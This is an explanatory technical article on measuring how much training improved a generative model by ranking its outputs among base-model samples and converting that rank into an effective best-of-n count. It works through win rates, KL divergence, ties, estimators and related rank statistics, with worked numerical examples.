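# Converting a policy's rank among base-model samples into an effective best-of-n count

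## Ranking a trained model's outputs among samples from its base model

An effective best-of-n count measures how much a round of training has improved a generative model, such as a language or image model. It is the number n for which the trained model does about as well as the model before training would if it made n attempts and kept the best. To find n, one collects outputs from the model before training, ranks the trained model's outputs among them by quality, and converts that rank into a count. Machine-learning researchers use these counts to compare training with repeated sampling, which needs no compute in advance but a lot at every use. People who try to measure optimization in general, meaning how far a process has pushed outcomes up an ordering, have used closely related measures.

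The *base model* here is the model before the training under study, however much training came earlier. Many people use the name only for a model fresh from its first training on raw text. In *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the base model was a Google language model that had already been fine-tuned on answers people preferred. The trained model is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for anything that assigns probabilities to possible actions. A language model's actions are its possible answers to a prompt.

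A *score* is a number used to order outputs to the same prompt. It usually comes from a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Any rule can supply the score, but the quality of the ranking depends on the quality of the rule. In one test in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used the negative of an answer's length as the score, so the shortest answer ranked highest.

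The *rank* of a policy's answer is the share of base-model answers to the same prompt that score lower, with a tie counting as half. For example, suppose we draw 100 answers to "What is a large language model?" from the base model and one from the policy, then score them all. If the policy's answer scores 3.1, higher than 90 of the base answers and lower than the other 10, its rank is 0.90, or the 90th percentile. These scores are invented, but the prompt is an example from Balashankar and colleagues, who drew 100 base answers for each training prompt and trained their policies on the resulting ranks or on simple functions of them. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also uses rank as a reward, under the name "win-rate reward", and notes that a fixed bank of base answers, collected once, is enough to estimate it.

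We can measure a trained model against *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n samples from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. This simple method can compete with training. In a 2022 post for OpenAI, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao report that for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts visited many more websites than one. Even best-of-4 gave a significant boost in human preferences.

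### What a rank keeps and what it discards

Reward-model scores have no natural zero or unit. Doubling every score in the example and adding ten raises the policy's answer to 16.2, but it still beats the same 90 base answers, so its rank is still 0.90. Balashankar and colleagues prove that rank stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation, including ones that stretch one part of the scale more than another.

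This matters because the reward scale differs from prompt to prompt. The same researchers took ten random prompts from a dataset of requests for help, scored 100 base-model answers to each, and plotted the scores against their ranks. A perfectly calibrated reward model would have put all the points on one diagonal line, but on most prompts they were well off it, by amounts that depended on the prompt. A score of 3.1 may therefore be near the top for one prompt and mediocre for another. Averaging raw scores over many prompts mixes these scales, a problem that averaging ranks avoids.

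A rank doesn't show how far apart the scores are. *A universal score for optimizers*, a forum post, proposes scoring an agent by its chance of losing to a bot that acts at random, which also depends only on order. A commenter objected with an example. One agent can get 0, 0.9 or 1 and gets 0.9, while another can get 0, 0.1 or 1 and gets 0.1. Both come second out of three, though intuitively the first did far better. The post's author was not persuaded, arguing that in a setting without chance, a utility function is arbitrary beyond the ordering it encodes. Losing the margins may matter little for reward models, whose scale is more or less arbitrary anyway, but it could matter a lot for something like the share of test cases a program passes.

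When no two answers tie, the rank of a base-model sample is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the base model or scorer. Much of the arithmetic of effective n relies on this property, which follows almost directly from the definition of rank. The top tenth of base answers is the highest-scoring tenth of what the base model produces, so a fresh base answer has a one in ten chance of landing there, and the same reasoning applies to any other slice.

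Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) build a training method on this fact in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*. Their method needs a normalizing constant that depends on how the base model's rewards are distributed. They calculate that if the rewards follow a bell curve, a usable estimate of that constant could take around 10^40 samples. Replacing the rewards with ranks makes the distribution flat and known in advance, so the constant has a short exact formula. *Whether or Where?* (2026) applies the same step to best-of-n, where drawing more samples only moves the winner's position among base ranks closer to 1, and the winner depends only on how the samples are ordered.

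Because the ranks of the base model's own answers are uniform, one in ten of those answers falls in the top tenth. The single policy answer in the example could therefore easily have come from a policy that training had not changed, so any claim about the policy needs an average over many answers.

When scores tie, the rank is no longer uniformly distributed. Suppose the base model could give only two answers to the prompt, a one-line definition and a longer explanation, and the longer one scores higher.

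| Answer | Probability under the base model | Probability under the policy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line definition | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Longer explanation | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The longer explanation beats the 80% of base samples that are one-liners and ties with the other 20%, which gives 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Ranks now take only two values, but the average rank of a base sample is still 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5, as in the uniform case, because a tie counts as half. Matrenok and colleagues count a tie as a full win in their "quantile reward". That makes no difference when scores are continuous, but here it would give the base model an average of 0.84 against itself. They derive a separate version of their method for scores with few possible values.

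### Average rank and win rate

The *win rate* is the chance that a policy answer beats a randomly drawn base answer to the same prompt, again with half credit for a tie. It equals the policy's average rank, because a single policy answer's rank is its chance of beating a random base answer, and averaging that chance over policy answers gives the win rate.

Three policy answers with ranks of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.96 among the same 100 base answers win 90, 60 and 96 of their pairings. Their combined win rate is 246 out of 300, or 0.82, which equals the mean of the three ranks. In the two-answer example, the policy's win rate is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.70. Beirami and colleagues state this equality between win rate and mean rank as a lemma, calling rank "calibrated reward". *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) likewise connects win rate to the expected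 quantile a policy reaches.

The identity holds only when the same scorer produces both the average rank and the win rate, and published win rates often come from a different scorer than the one used in training. Balashankar and colleagues, for example, trained against one reward model and measured win rates with a larger one. A policy can therefore have a high average rank under its training scorer and a lower win rate under another.

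### KL divergence, nats and bits

Unlike rank, which gives an output's position in an ordering, *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the base model's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the base model, averaged over the policy's outputs.

In the two-answer example, the policy triples the chance of the longer explanation and halves the chance of the one-liner. With natural logarithms, which give the divergence in *nats*, the result is 0.6 × log 3 + 0.4 × log ½ = 0.66 − 0.28 = 0.38 nats. Base-2 logarithms give *bits*, and since one nat is about 1.44 bits, the same divergence is 0.55 bits. It would be zero only if the policy and the base model assigned identical probabilities. The divergence also depends on the order of the two models, and swapping them gives 0.33 nats.

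A policy that always gave the longer explanation would have a KL divergence of log 5 from the base model, about 1.61 nats or 2.32 bits, because it puts all its probability on something the base model does one time in five. In their OpenAI post, Hilton and Gao use this kind of case to explain why they treat KL divergence as a measure of "how much optimization we have done". If a procedure keeps sampling until an output falls in a chosen subset, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability under the base model, so a rarer subset gives a larger divergence. Beirami and colleagues instead take a small divergence as a sign that the policy has largely kept the base model's capabilities.

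The calculation uses no scores. If the scorer's ranking were reversed, so that the one-liner was the better answer, the policy in the table would still be 0.38 nats from the base model, but its win rate would drop from 0.70 to 0.30.

### Why restate a rank as a number of tries

It is hard to tell how much optimization an average rank of 0.90 represents, or whether 0.99 represents a little more or a lot more. The gap between them is nine percentile points, the same as from 0.50 to 0.59. *A universal score for optimizers* counts getting from the top 10% of outcomes to the top 1% as exactly as "hard" as getting from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, even though the first step is nine percentile points and the second is only 0.9.

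The difference between average ranks of 0.90 and 0.99 is clearer when each is converted to a number of tries. If we draw ten answers from the base model and set one aside at random, that one has a one in ten chance of being the best, barring ties. The best of the other nine therefore beats it nine times in ten. So an average rank of 0.90 equals the best of 9 tries, and by the same argument, 0.99 equals the best of 99.

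The effective n has no upper limit. When the base model has so many possible outputs that it practically never repeats one, a policy that always gave the highest-scoring answer would have an average rank of 1. No finite n reaches that rank, since Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n beats a base sample at most n times in n + 1. With only a few possible outputs, the conversion from rank to n can be badly misleading. The policy that always gives the longer explanation gives the higher-scoring of the two possible answers every time, yet its average rank is 0.9, which converts to best-of-nine. That understates the policy, because ties are so common that best-of-nine itself has an average rank of only 0.83.

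Any such count also depends on the base model. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a forum post that reviews several proposals, starts from the default probability of doing at least as well as one did. A commenter objects that finding the right default is "the entire problem", since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. This is much less of a problem for trained models, because the default is an actual model that anyone with access can sample from. But someone still has to choose the sampling settings, which are effectively part of the base model. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) tried four strengths of guidance, a sampling setting of image models, on a separate set of prompts before fixing one for the base model. The usual setting gave almost the same results in that case, but this shouldn't be assumed elsewhere.

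Saying a policy is "worth n base samples" can mean at least three things. The *rank-equivalent n* is the n at which best-of-n has the same average rank as the policy. An average rank of 0.90 gives an n of nine. The *KL-equivalent n* is the n at which a standard formula for best-of-n gives the policy's KL divergence. Hilton and Gao write in the OpenAI post that reinforcement learning, in settings such as summarization, typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and that best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach the same KL divergence. The *exchange rate*, Bhatnagar's term, is the lowest n at which best-of-n sampling from the base model matches the accuracy of a single sample from the trained model. Accuracy here means judging each output right or wrong, and an answer that outscores 90 of 100 base answers can still be wrong.

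The three numbers can differ, even for one policy on one set of prompts. The exchange rate can also vary with the picker, the scorer that chooses among the base model's samples. For the main image model in Bhatnagar's study, the rate was 7.5 with a picker that always recognized a correct image and more than 32 with pickers usable in practice.

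## The formulas that turn a rank into n

To convert a rank into n, we need to know what ranks best-of-n produces. Without ties, base-model ranks are uniform, so the chance that one base answer ranks at or below some value u is u. The rank of best-of-n's answer, U, is at or below u exactly when all n of its base answers are, and the chance of that is u^n.

For example, the best of nine answers ranks below 0.9 with probability 0.9^9, or about 0.39. It therefore ranks in the top tenth about 61% of the time, compared with 10% for a single answer. It ranks in the bottom half about once in 500 tries.

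The slope of u^n is n·u^(n−1), which is the density of U, so U follows a Beta(n, 1) distribution. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) expresses the best-of-n policy as the base model's probability for each answer multiplied by n·u^(n−1), where u is the answer's rank. With n = 9, the best answers become nine times as likely as under the base model, those at rank 0.76 stay about as likely, and those at rank 0.5 become about 28 times less likely.

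### Solving for n

An average rank of 0.90 corresponds to nine tries, and the same argument works for any n. Best-of-n picks the highest of n base answers and is compared with one more. Each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the highest, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1), which is also its average rank. Averaging the rank u over its density n·u^(n−1) gives the same result.

If a policy has an average rank of w, setting w = n/(n + 1) and solving gives

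n = w/(1 − w).

The effective n is the policy's odds of winning, so a policy that wins four pairings for every one it loses has a win rate of 0.8 and an n of 4.

We can also start from the median rank m, the rank that half of the policy's answers exceed. For best-of-n, half the answers fall below m when m^n = ½, so

n = log(½)/log(m).

A maximum-likelihood estimate uses every rank separately. It is the n that would make the observed ranks most probable if they came from best-of-n. For k ranks, the logarithm of their joint density is k·log n + (n − 1) × (the sum of log U). This is highest when

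n = 1/(the average of −log U),

with natural logarithms. The quantity −log U is zero for an answer at the very top and grows as the rank falls, and for best-of-n it averages exactly 1/n. *Computation of Power Loss in Likelihood Ratio Tests* (2007) gives maximum-likelihood estimators of this kind for the general case, in which any starting distribution is raised to an unknown power.

The three policy answers in the earlier example had ranks of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.96. Their mean is 0.82, which gives an n of 4.6. Their median is 0.90, which gives 6.6. The maximum-likelihood estimate is also 4.6. With only three answers, the difference between 4.6 and 6.6 could easily be chance.

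For a true best-of-n sampler, the formulas agree apart from sampling error. For other policies, they can differ greatly. Suppose 90% of a policy's answers have a rank of 0.99 and the other 10% have a rank of 0.01. The mean rank is 0.892, so the mean formula gives an n of 8.3. The median formula gives 69 because the failures don't affect the median. Maximum likelihood gives 2.1 because best-of-n with a large n would almost never produce a rank of 0.01, so even a few such answers lower the estimate sharply. A single answer that loses to every base sample has an estimated rank of 0, which makes −log U infinite and the maximum likelihood estimate zero.

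The mean is usually the safest choice because it can be read as a win rate and, with many answers, no single one can change it much. Maximum likelihood makes better use of the data if the policy behaves like best-of-n, but that assumption is often in doubt.

### Why "top 1%" doesn't mean 100 tries

People often use a looser conversion, in which an answer in the top fraction q counts as the best of 1/q tries, so one in the top 1% counts as the best of 100. The table compares this conversion with the formulas for the mean and the median.

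| Rank | n if it is the mean rank (win rate) | n if it is the median rank | Loose reading, 1/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 3.1 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 0.98 | 49 | 34.3 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 69.0 | 100 |

Each n in the bottom row counts the base model's tries under a different definition. With 99 tries, its best answer has an average rank of 0.99. With 69, it has an even chance of beating rank 0.99. If it keeps trying until an answer beats rank 0.99, it needs 100 tries on average. Stopping at 100 would succeed only 63% of the time, because that average includes some runs that take much longer.

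For the same rank, the median formula gives a smaller n than the mean formula because best-of-n ranks cluster near 1, and occasional poor results lower the mean much more than the median. The best of 69 tries has a median rank of 0.99 but a mean rank of 0.986. At high ranks, putting a median into the mean formula therefore overstates n by more than 40%.

The loose reading, 1/(1 − w), is always exactly one higher than the mean formula, w/(1 − w). The difference hardly matters when n is around 100, but it matters a lot when n is small. A policy that training has not changed has a win rate of 0.5, so the loose reading gives an n of 2, while the mean formula gives 1.

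"In the top 1%" is also ambiguous. It can describe an answer at the 99th percentile or answers spread across the range above it. Beirami and colleagues analyze rewind-and-repeat, a procedure that resamples the base model until an answer reaches a set score. If 1% of base answers reach that score, the procedure uses 100 samples on average and its win rate is 0.995. That win rate converts to an n of 199, about twice the average number of samples used.

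Averaging scores before looking up the rank gives another value of n. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a page of formulas and code, tabulates the average of the best of n draws from a bell curve. The best of 61 draws averages 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which is the 99th percentile. So if base-model scores follow a bell curve, a policy whose average *score* sits at the 99th percentile is worth about 61 draws, compared with 99 for a policy whose average *rank* is 0.99. One of the page's approximations puts the average best score at rank 0.5264^(1/n), close to the median rank of 0.5^(1/n), so averaging scores first gives nearly the same n as the median formula, but only when scores are bell-shaped.

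The result also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after converting to n. Gui and colleagues point out that best-of-n has the same win rate on every prompt, so its overall win rate is also n/(n + 1). A trained model may improve much more on some prompts than on others. Suppose its win rate is 0.99 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the rest. The overall win rate is 0.745, which converts to 2.9. Converting each half first gives 99 and 1, which average 50. Both calculations are correct, but best-of-n used on every prompt would match the model's overall win rate at n = 2.9, not 50.

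### Fractional n and win rates below one half

An n of 4.6 is between best-of-four, which wins 80% of the time, and best-of-five, which wins 83.3%. Drawing 4.6 samples is impossible, but Beirami and colleagues note that their formula for best-of-n's probabilities extends to any real n of at least 1. They add that it may not be obvious how to sample from the policy when n is not an integer. They use the extension in proofs, and other researchers use it when training models to imitate best-of-n.

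One way is to draw base answers one at a time and accept an answer of rank u with probability u^(n−1), which rises to 1 for an answer at the top. The accepted answers have exactly the density n·u^(n−1), and the procedure needs n draws on average, whether or not n is a whole number. If only the win rate has to match, it is simpler to mix two whole-number values of n. Using best-of-five 60% of the time and best-of-four otherwise gives a win rate of exactly 0.82, the same as the three answers above.

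A win rate below one half gives an n below 1. For example, a win rate of 0.25 gives an n of one third. Best-of-n sampling can't produce such a win rate, since even one try wins half the time. The policy's answers usually lose to the base model's on the chosen score, perhaps because training aimed at something else. The formula u^n still describes a valid distribution of ranks when n is less than 1, and *A class of Šidák-type tests based on maximal precedence and exceedance statistic* (2022) uses such powers for a test group whose values tend to be lower than the reference group's.

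An n below 1 is easier to picture as a worst-of-k count, where k is 1/n. The worst of k base answers has an average rank of 1/(k + 1), so a win rate of 0.25, or n = 1/3, corresponds to the worst of three. Only the averages match, because the worst of three answers has a different spread of ranks from the distribution u^(1/3).

Training can change a policy and still leave n at 1. A policy that always gave answers of middling rank would have a win rate of 0.5, and so would one that alternated between the best and worst answers the base model can produce.

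### The same formulas in older statistics

The family u^n is much older than language models. In 1945 Frank Wilcoxon introduced a test of whether one group's values tend to be higher than another's, using only the ranks of the values. To work out how often the test would detect a real difference, statisticians had to specify what that difference might look like. van Zwet (2012), in *Erich Lehmann on rank methods*, recalls that the obvious choice, shifting every value in one group by the same amount, made the calculations look very difficult. The results also depended on the shape of the original distribution.

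*The Power of Rank Tests* (Lehmann, 1953) avoided both problems by applying a function to the distribution itself. If F(x) is the chance that a value from one group is at most x, for the other group it is K(F(x)). Raising F to a power is an obvious choice of K. For a given K, the distribution of the ranks doesn't depend on F, for the same reason that a policy's rank doesn't depend on the reward model's scale. By van Zwet's account, Lehmann did this largely for convenience, because researchers usually have only a vague idea of which differences are plausible and might as well pick one that makes the mathematics easy.

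This convenient choice is exactly right for best-of-n. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023), which uses rank tests to find anomalies in data, notes that F^k is the distribution of the highest of k draws from F. A draw from F^k beats a draw from F with probability k/(k + 1), which is the win rate Gui and colleagues prove for best-of-n.

The win rate also has an older name, the AUC ("area under the curve"), a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) uses the term for the probability that a value from one group is lower than a value from the other. The Mann–Whitney statistic, which leads to the same test as Wilcoxon's, counts the pairs in which a member of one group beats a member of the other. Dividing it by the total number of pairs estimates the AUC. The three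 policy answers that won 246 of their 300 pairings had a Mann–Whitney statistic of 246, which gives an estimated AUC of 0.82. A policy's win rate therefore measures how well scores alone separate its answers from the base model's.

The 2025 paper also stresses that one group can have an advantage in random pairings even when neither group is better throughout the range. For example, the policy with ranks of 0.99 and 0.01 wins 89% of its pairings, but it gives answers from the bottom 1% about ten times as often as the base model does.

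Lehmann's work also gives a reason to prefer the average rank. Suppose a policy usually behaves like the base model but occasionally takes the better of two answers. As van Zwet explains, Lehmann showed that Wilcoxon's test is the most powerful rank test for detecting a small amount of this mixing. The test uses the sum of the ranks, so no other rank statistic detects such mixing better than the average rank.

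Medical statisticians use a close relative of the family. *Erich Leo Lehmann* (2012), a survey of Lehmann's life and work, connects Lehmann's alternatives to the proportional hazards model, a standard tool for survival data, and to the curves that describe the accuracy of diagnostic tests. *Meta-analysis and meta-modelling for diagnostic problems* (Charoensawat, Böhning and colleagues, 2014) compares studies of the same medical test that used different cut-offs for a positive result. A looser cut-off catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy people, without making the test more accurate. The paper therefore models the share of sick patients who test positive as the share of healthy people who do, raised to a power that can be calculated from the two shares at a single cut-off.

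Their model is a mirror image of u^n because it raises the upper part of the distribution to a power, whereas best-of-n raises the lower part. Statisticians call the best-of-n version "proportional reversed hazards". We can still calculate n from a single cut-off u, as the logarithm of the share of policy answers that rank below u, divided by the logarithm of u. For instance, if 39% of a policy's answers rank below 0.9, n is about 9. The median formula is the special case in which the share is one half. A policy that doesn't behave like best-of-n will give a different n at different cut-offs.

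### Ties make n too small

All these formulas assume that scores never tie. Gui and colleagues call this assumption mild in practice because a language model can produce a vast number of responses. It is reasonable for long answers scored by a reward model, but much less so when a prompt has one obvious answer or the scorer can only pass or fail an answer.

With ties, n/(n + 1) is an upper limit on best-of-n's win rate, as Beirami and colleagues proved, rather than its exact value. The argument with n + 1 draws helps explain why. If we broke every tie at random, the win rate would be exactly n/(n + 1). But a tie usually counts as half a win, which lowers the win rate whenever two or more of best-of-n's draws tie with the opponent for the highest score. If exactly two do, for example, best-of-n would have two chances in three of winning a random tie-break, but it gets only half credit.

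They also limit the gap to at most (n − 1)/2 times the chance that two base-model answers to the prompt are identical. If no answer has a probability above δ, the gap is at most (n − 1)δ/2. This bound can be very loose. For 1,000 equally likely answers and an n of 100, it allows a gap of 0.05, enough to make best-of-100 look like best-of-16. The actual gap is less than 0.00001, and the computed n is 99.9.

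The probability of the highest-scoring answer usually matters more. If the base model gives that answer with probability ε, a policy that always gives it ties with a share ε of base samples, so its average rank is 1 − ε/2, the highest any policy can reach. The computed n therefore can never exceed 2/ε − 1. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap between best-of-n's average rank and 1 approaches ε/2 as n grows.

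If the top answer has a probability of 0.1, this ceiling is 19, even for the best of a thousand samples. With two equally likely answers, it is 3. At a probability of 0.01, the ceiling is 199, but the distortion begins well below that. By their formula for the smallest possible gap, best-of-100 converts to at most 95.

Their analysis assumes that every distinct answer has its own score, so ties arise only when the base model repeats itself. The same reasoning applies when different answers share a score, if we treat each score level as one answer. Suppose a base model passes a programming test 30% of the time. A policy that always passes has an average rank of 0.85, which converts to n = 5.7. Further training couldn't raise that number, because every passing program gets the same score.

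With ties, the formula w/(1 − w) gives a lower bound on the true rank-equivalent n. If a policy has the same average rank w as best-of-n, then w is at most n/(n + 1), so the formula returns at most n.

When we know the probabilities of the possible scores, we can avoid the error by calculating best-of-n's average rank directly. Beirami and colleagues place the base model's answers side by side on a line from 0 to 1, from worst to best, and give each a width equal to its probability. Drawing a sample means picking a random point on the line, and best-of-n picks n points and keeps the one furthest to the right. The chance that best-of-n returns a given answer is the position of the answer's right edge to the power n, minus the position of its left edge to the power n.

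In the earlier example with two possible answers, the one-line definition covers ranks from 0 to 0.8, so best-of-n returns it with probability 0.8^n. The policy in that example had a win rate of 0.70, which the simple formula converts to n = 2.3. But the policy gives the one-line definition 40% of the time, and 0.8^n equals 0.4 when n is 4.1, so the simple formula underestimates n by nearly half.

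## Estimating the rank from a limited number of samples

The conversion formulas need a policy's true average rank, which we can only estimate. For each prompt, we draw m answers from the base model and at least one from the policy, score them all with the same scorer, and rank each policy answer among the m base answers. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that counting a tie as half gives the same win rate as settling each tied pairing with a coin flip. We then average the ranks within each prompt and across prompts, convert the average to n, and report n with an interval.

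The share of base answers that the policy answer beats is an unbiased estimate of its rank (correct on average) as long as the policy answer isn't part of the pool. For an answer taken from the pool, such as the one best-of-n picks, *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) divides its position from the bottom by m + 1, where m is the pool size. This estimate is unbiased when no scores tie. The top answer in a pool of 100 therefore gets a rank of 100/101, or about 0.990.

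Policy answers to the same prompt are ranked against the same pool of base-model samples, so their errors are not independent. We should therefore compute the interval by resampling whole prompts, which is called bootstrapping. We draw prompts at random, allowing repeats, until we have as many as in the original set, then recompute the average rank. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages gives an interval for the rank, and converting its two ends gives an interval for n. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) bootstraps prompts this way to compare image models before and after training. The method fails when the policy never loses, because every resample then gives a rank of 1 and the interval has zero width.

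### Why a large n is hard to measure

Suppose a policy answer beats all 100 base answers sampled for its prompt. Its estimated rank is 1, which converts to an infinite n, but its true rank could easily be lower. An answer of rank q beats all m base answers with probability q^m, so setting q^m = 0.05 gives the 95% lower limit on the rank. For m = 100, this limit is about 0.970, which converts to an n of about 33, or 34 with the looser formula 1/(1 − q).

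If a policy's answer beats all m base answers, we can be confident that its n is at least about m/3. Establishing an n of 60,000 this way, the figure in the OpenAI post, would take around 180,000 base answers to a single prompt. The bound would apply only to that one answer, and the policy's other answers may be much worse.

Averaging over many prompts reduces the error in the win rate w, but converting w to n = w/(1 − w) multiplies the remaining error by roughly the slope, 1/(1 − w)², which equals (n + 1)². Suppose a policy wins 396 of 400 independent pairings. Its win rate is 0.99 with a standard error of 0.005, so n is 99 with a standard error of about 50.

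The uncertainty is also lopsided. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, for probabilities estimated by direct sampling. For 396 wins out of 400, the interval runs from about 0.975 to 0.996, which converts to an n between 38 and 256.

The table shows how the required number of samples grows with n.

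| n | Win rate | Base answers one policy answer must beat to certify n | Independent pairings for a 10% standard error in n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 14 | 625 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 29 | 1,100 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 299 | 10,100 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 2,995 | 100,100 |

When n is large, the precision depends almost entirely on how many pairings the policy loses, and a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 losses. Comparing each policy answer with a pool of base answers reduces the number of prompts needed, but not the number of answers. If a policy behaves like best-of-99 on every prompt, 200 prompts with one policy answer and 100 base answers each are about as informative as 10,000 prompts with one of each. Both designs use roughly 20,000 answers.

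### One n for many prompts

In the earlier example, where the policy improved on only half the prompts, the pooled n was 2.9. Matching the policy prompt by prompt takes an average of 99 tries on the prompts where it improved and one on the others, so the per-prompt values average 50.

Matching the overall win rate takes far fewer tries because the first few help most. Going from one try to three on every prompt raises the win rate from 0.5 to 0.75, whereas most of the 99 tries add only small gains near the top. The pooled n is usually the right choice for estimating how much sampling would replace the training. But it doesn't show that training changed nothing on half the prompts, so the spread of win rates is also worth reporting.

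The average of per-prompt values is also very hard to estimate. If a policy's true win rate on a prompt is 0.99, it wins all 100 of 100 independent pairings 37% of the time. The estimated n for that prompt is then infinite, and a single such prompt makes the average infinite. The median avoids this problem, but it is a different quantity from the average.

For accuracy, pooling can change the shape of the curve. If the base model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially with k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that when success rates follow a Beta distribution across problems, the average failure rate shrinks only as a power of k. Problems that the model almost never solves account for most of the failures at large k, so a few of them can have a large effect on an exchange rate, which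 depends on the base model's average accuracy over repeated attempts.

### Getting every n from one pool

The OpenAI post describes an estimator of best-of-n performance, which it credits to an appendix of the WebGPT paper. Given a pool of m answers, the estimator averages the result of best-of-n over every possible subset of n answers. This wastes fewer samples than running best-of-n many times and averaging the results.

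Suppose the pool has five answers and n is 2, so there are ten possible pairs. The top answer is the better one in four pairs, the second in three, the third in two and the fourth in one. The estimate is therefore a weighted average of the answers' quality, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. In general, the answer in position k from the bottom has a weight of

C(k − 1, n − 1)/C(m, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The quality being averaged can come from a different scorer than the one that orders the answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the estimator in this way, selecting answers with one reward model and judging them with a larger one.

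The same pool works for every n up to m, and the estimate is unbiased for each. The estimate gets noisier as n approaches m, because the top answer has a weight of n/m. Wang and Ying apply the method to pools of 128 images per prompt. At n = 64, the top image has half the weight in the estimate for its prompt, and at n = 128 it has all the weight. *Whether or Where?* shows that the gain from one more sample depends mainly on how quality changes near rank 1 − 1/n, where a pool has few answers when n is large.

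Jacobson and colleagues used the estimator to check the formula n/(n + 1) on pools of 960 answers per prompt. Without ties, the estimator and the formula agree exactly for any pool size. But they had stored their scores at low precision, so on average only 6% to 40% of the values in a pool were distinct. Even so, for n of 80 or more, the measured average rank was at most about 0.001 below the formula's value. A gap of 0.001 would make best-of-80 look like best-of-74.

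When answers are simply right or wrong, the same averaging gives *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of the m answers are correct, the estimate is

1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k).

With three correct answers out of ten, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain no correct answer, so the unbiased estimate of pass@2 is 24/45, or 0.53. Using the observed success rate of 0.3 in 1 − (1 − p)² gives 0.51, and this shortcut is too low on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the distribution and variance of the unbiased estimate for a finite number of runs.

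If the picker always recognizes a correct answer, we can read the exchange rate off the base model's pass@k curve. If the curve hasn't reached the policy's single-attempt accuracy by k = m, we can conclude only that the rate is probably above m.

### Rough ranks are often enough for training

Training can use much rougher rank estimates than measurement can, because it averages over many updates. Matrenok and colleagues used 1 to 20 base answers per prompt to estimate ranks. With a single base answer, every estimated rank is 0 or 1, barring ties, yet that was enough to train their best models on one dataset.

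More base answers kept improving the results when the training answers came from the base model itself, but helped very little when the training answers came from a stronger model. The researchers explain that the stronger model's answers lie in the sparse upper tail of the base scores, where a few more base answers don't necessarily make the rank more precise.

Some methods rank answers against the model being trained, which changes during training. In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) train models for later use with best-of-N. They weight each answer by the best-of-N density, N·P^(N−1), where P is the answer's rank among the current model's answers, estimated from the current batch. A small batch can distort these weights badly. When N is 16, the best of eight answers beats seven eighths of its batch and gets a weight of 2.2, but if its true rank were 0.99, the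 weight should be 13.8.

*Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) proves a limit on the error in ranks estimated from a group of scores, whatever the scores' scale. The paper presents this as a general guarantee and doesn't claim that it is tight. By its formula, the guarantee doesn't cover groups of fewer than 34 scores. It also excludes ranks close to 0 or 1, so it is little help when n is large.

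### Extrapolating beyond the pool

When a policy answer beats the whole pool, counting wins can't distinguish a rank of 0.999 from one of 0.999999. The scores might help distinguish them, since an answer far above the rest of the pool is probably rarer than one just above it. To use the scores this way, you usually have to assume something about the shape of the distribution's upper tail.

Jacobson and colleagues tested six ways of estimating the rank of the best answer in a batch from the batch's scores alone. With 15 answers, the best method had a typical error of 0.053 after a correction learned from other prompts. Always guessing the average rank of 15/16 would give an error of about 0.06, so the scores added little.

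With 240 answers, fitting a bell curve to all the scores without correction underestimated the rank by 0.014 on average. An error of that size would reduce an effective best-of-240 to best-of-54.

Fitting only the top scores may work better. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, examined sets of 5,000 scores and found that the upper tail closely followed a bell curve even when the rest did not. They used this to predict the average best score of N answers from far fewer than N answers. If the tail has this shape, their upper bound on the prediction error grows only with the square root of log N.

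Their guarantee applies to the score, though, and a small error in the score can produce a large error in n. If scores follow a bell curve, an error of 0.2 standard deviations near rank 0.9999 changes n by a factor of about 2.2.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation on a similar problem. They used a small set of queries to predict the highest probability with which any query in a large set would trigger an unwanted behavior. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the tail should follow a straight line after a suitable transformation, and they fitted that line to the ten largest values.

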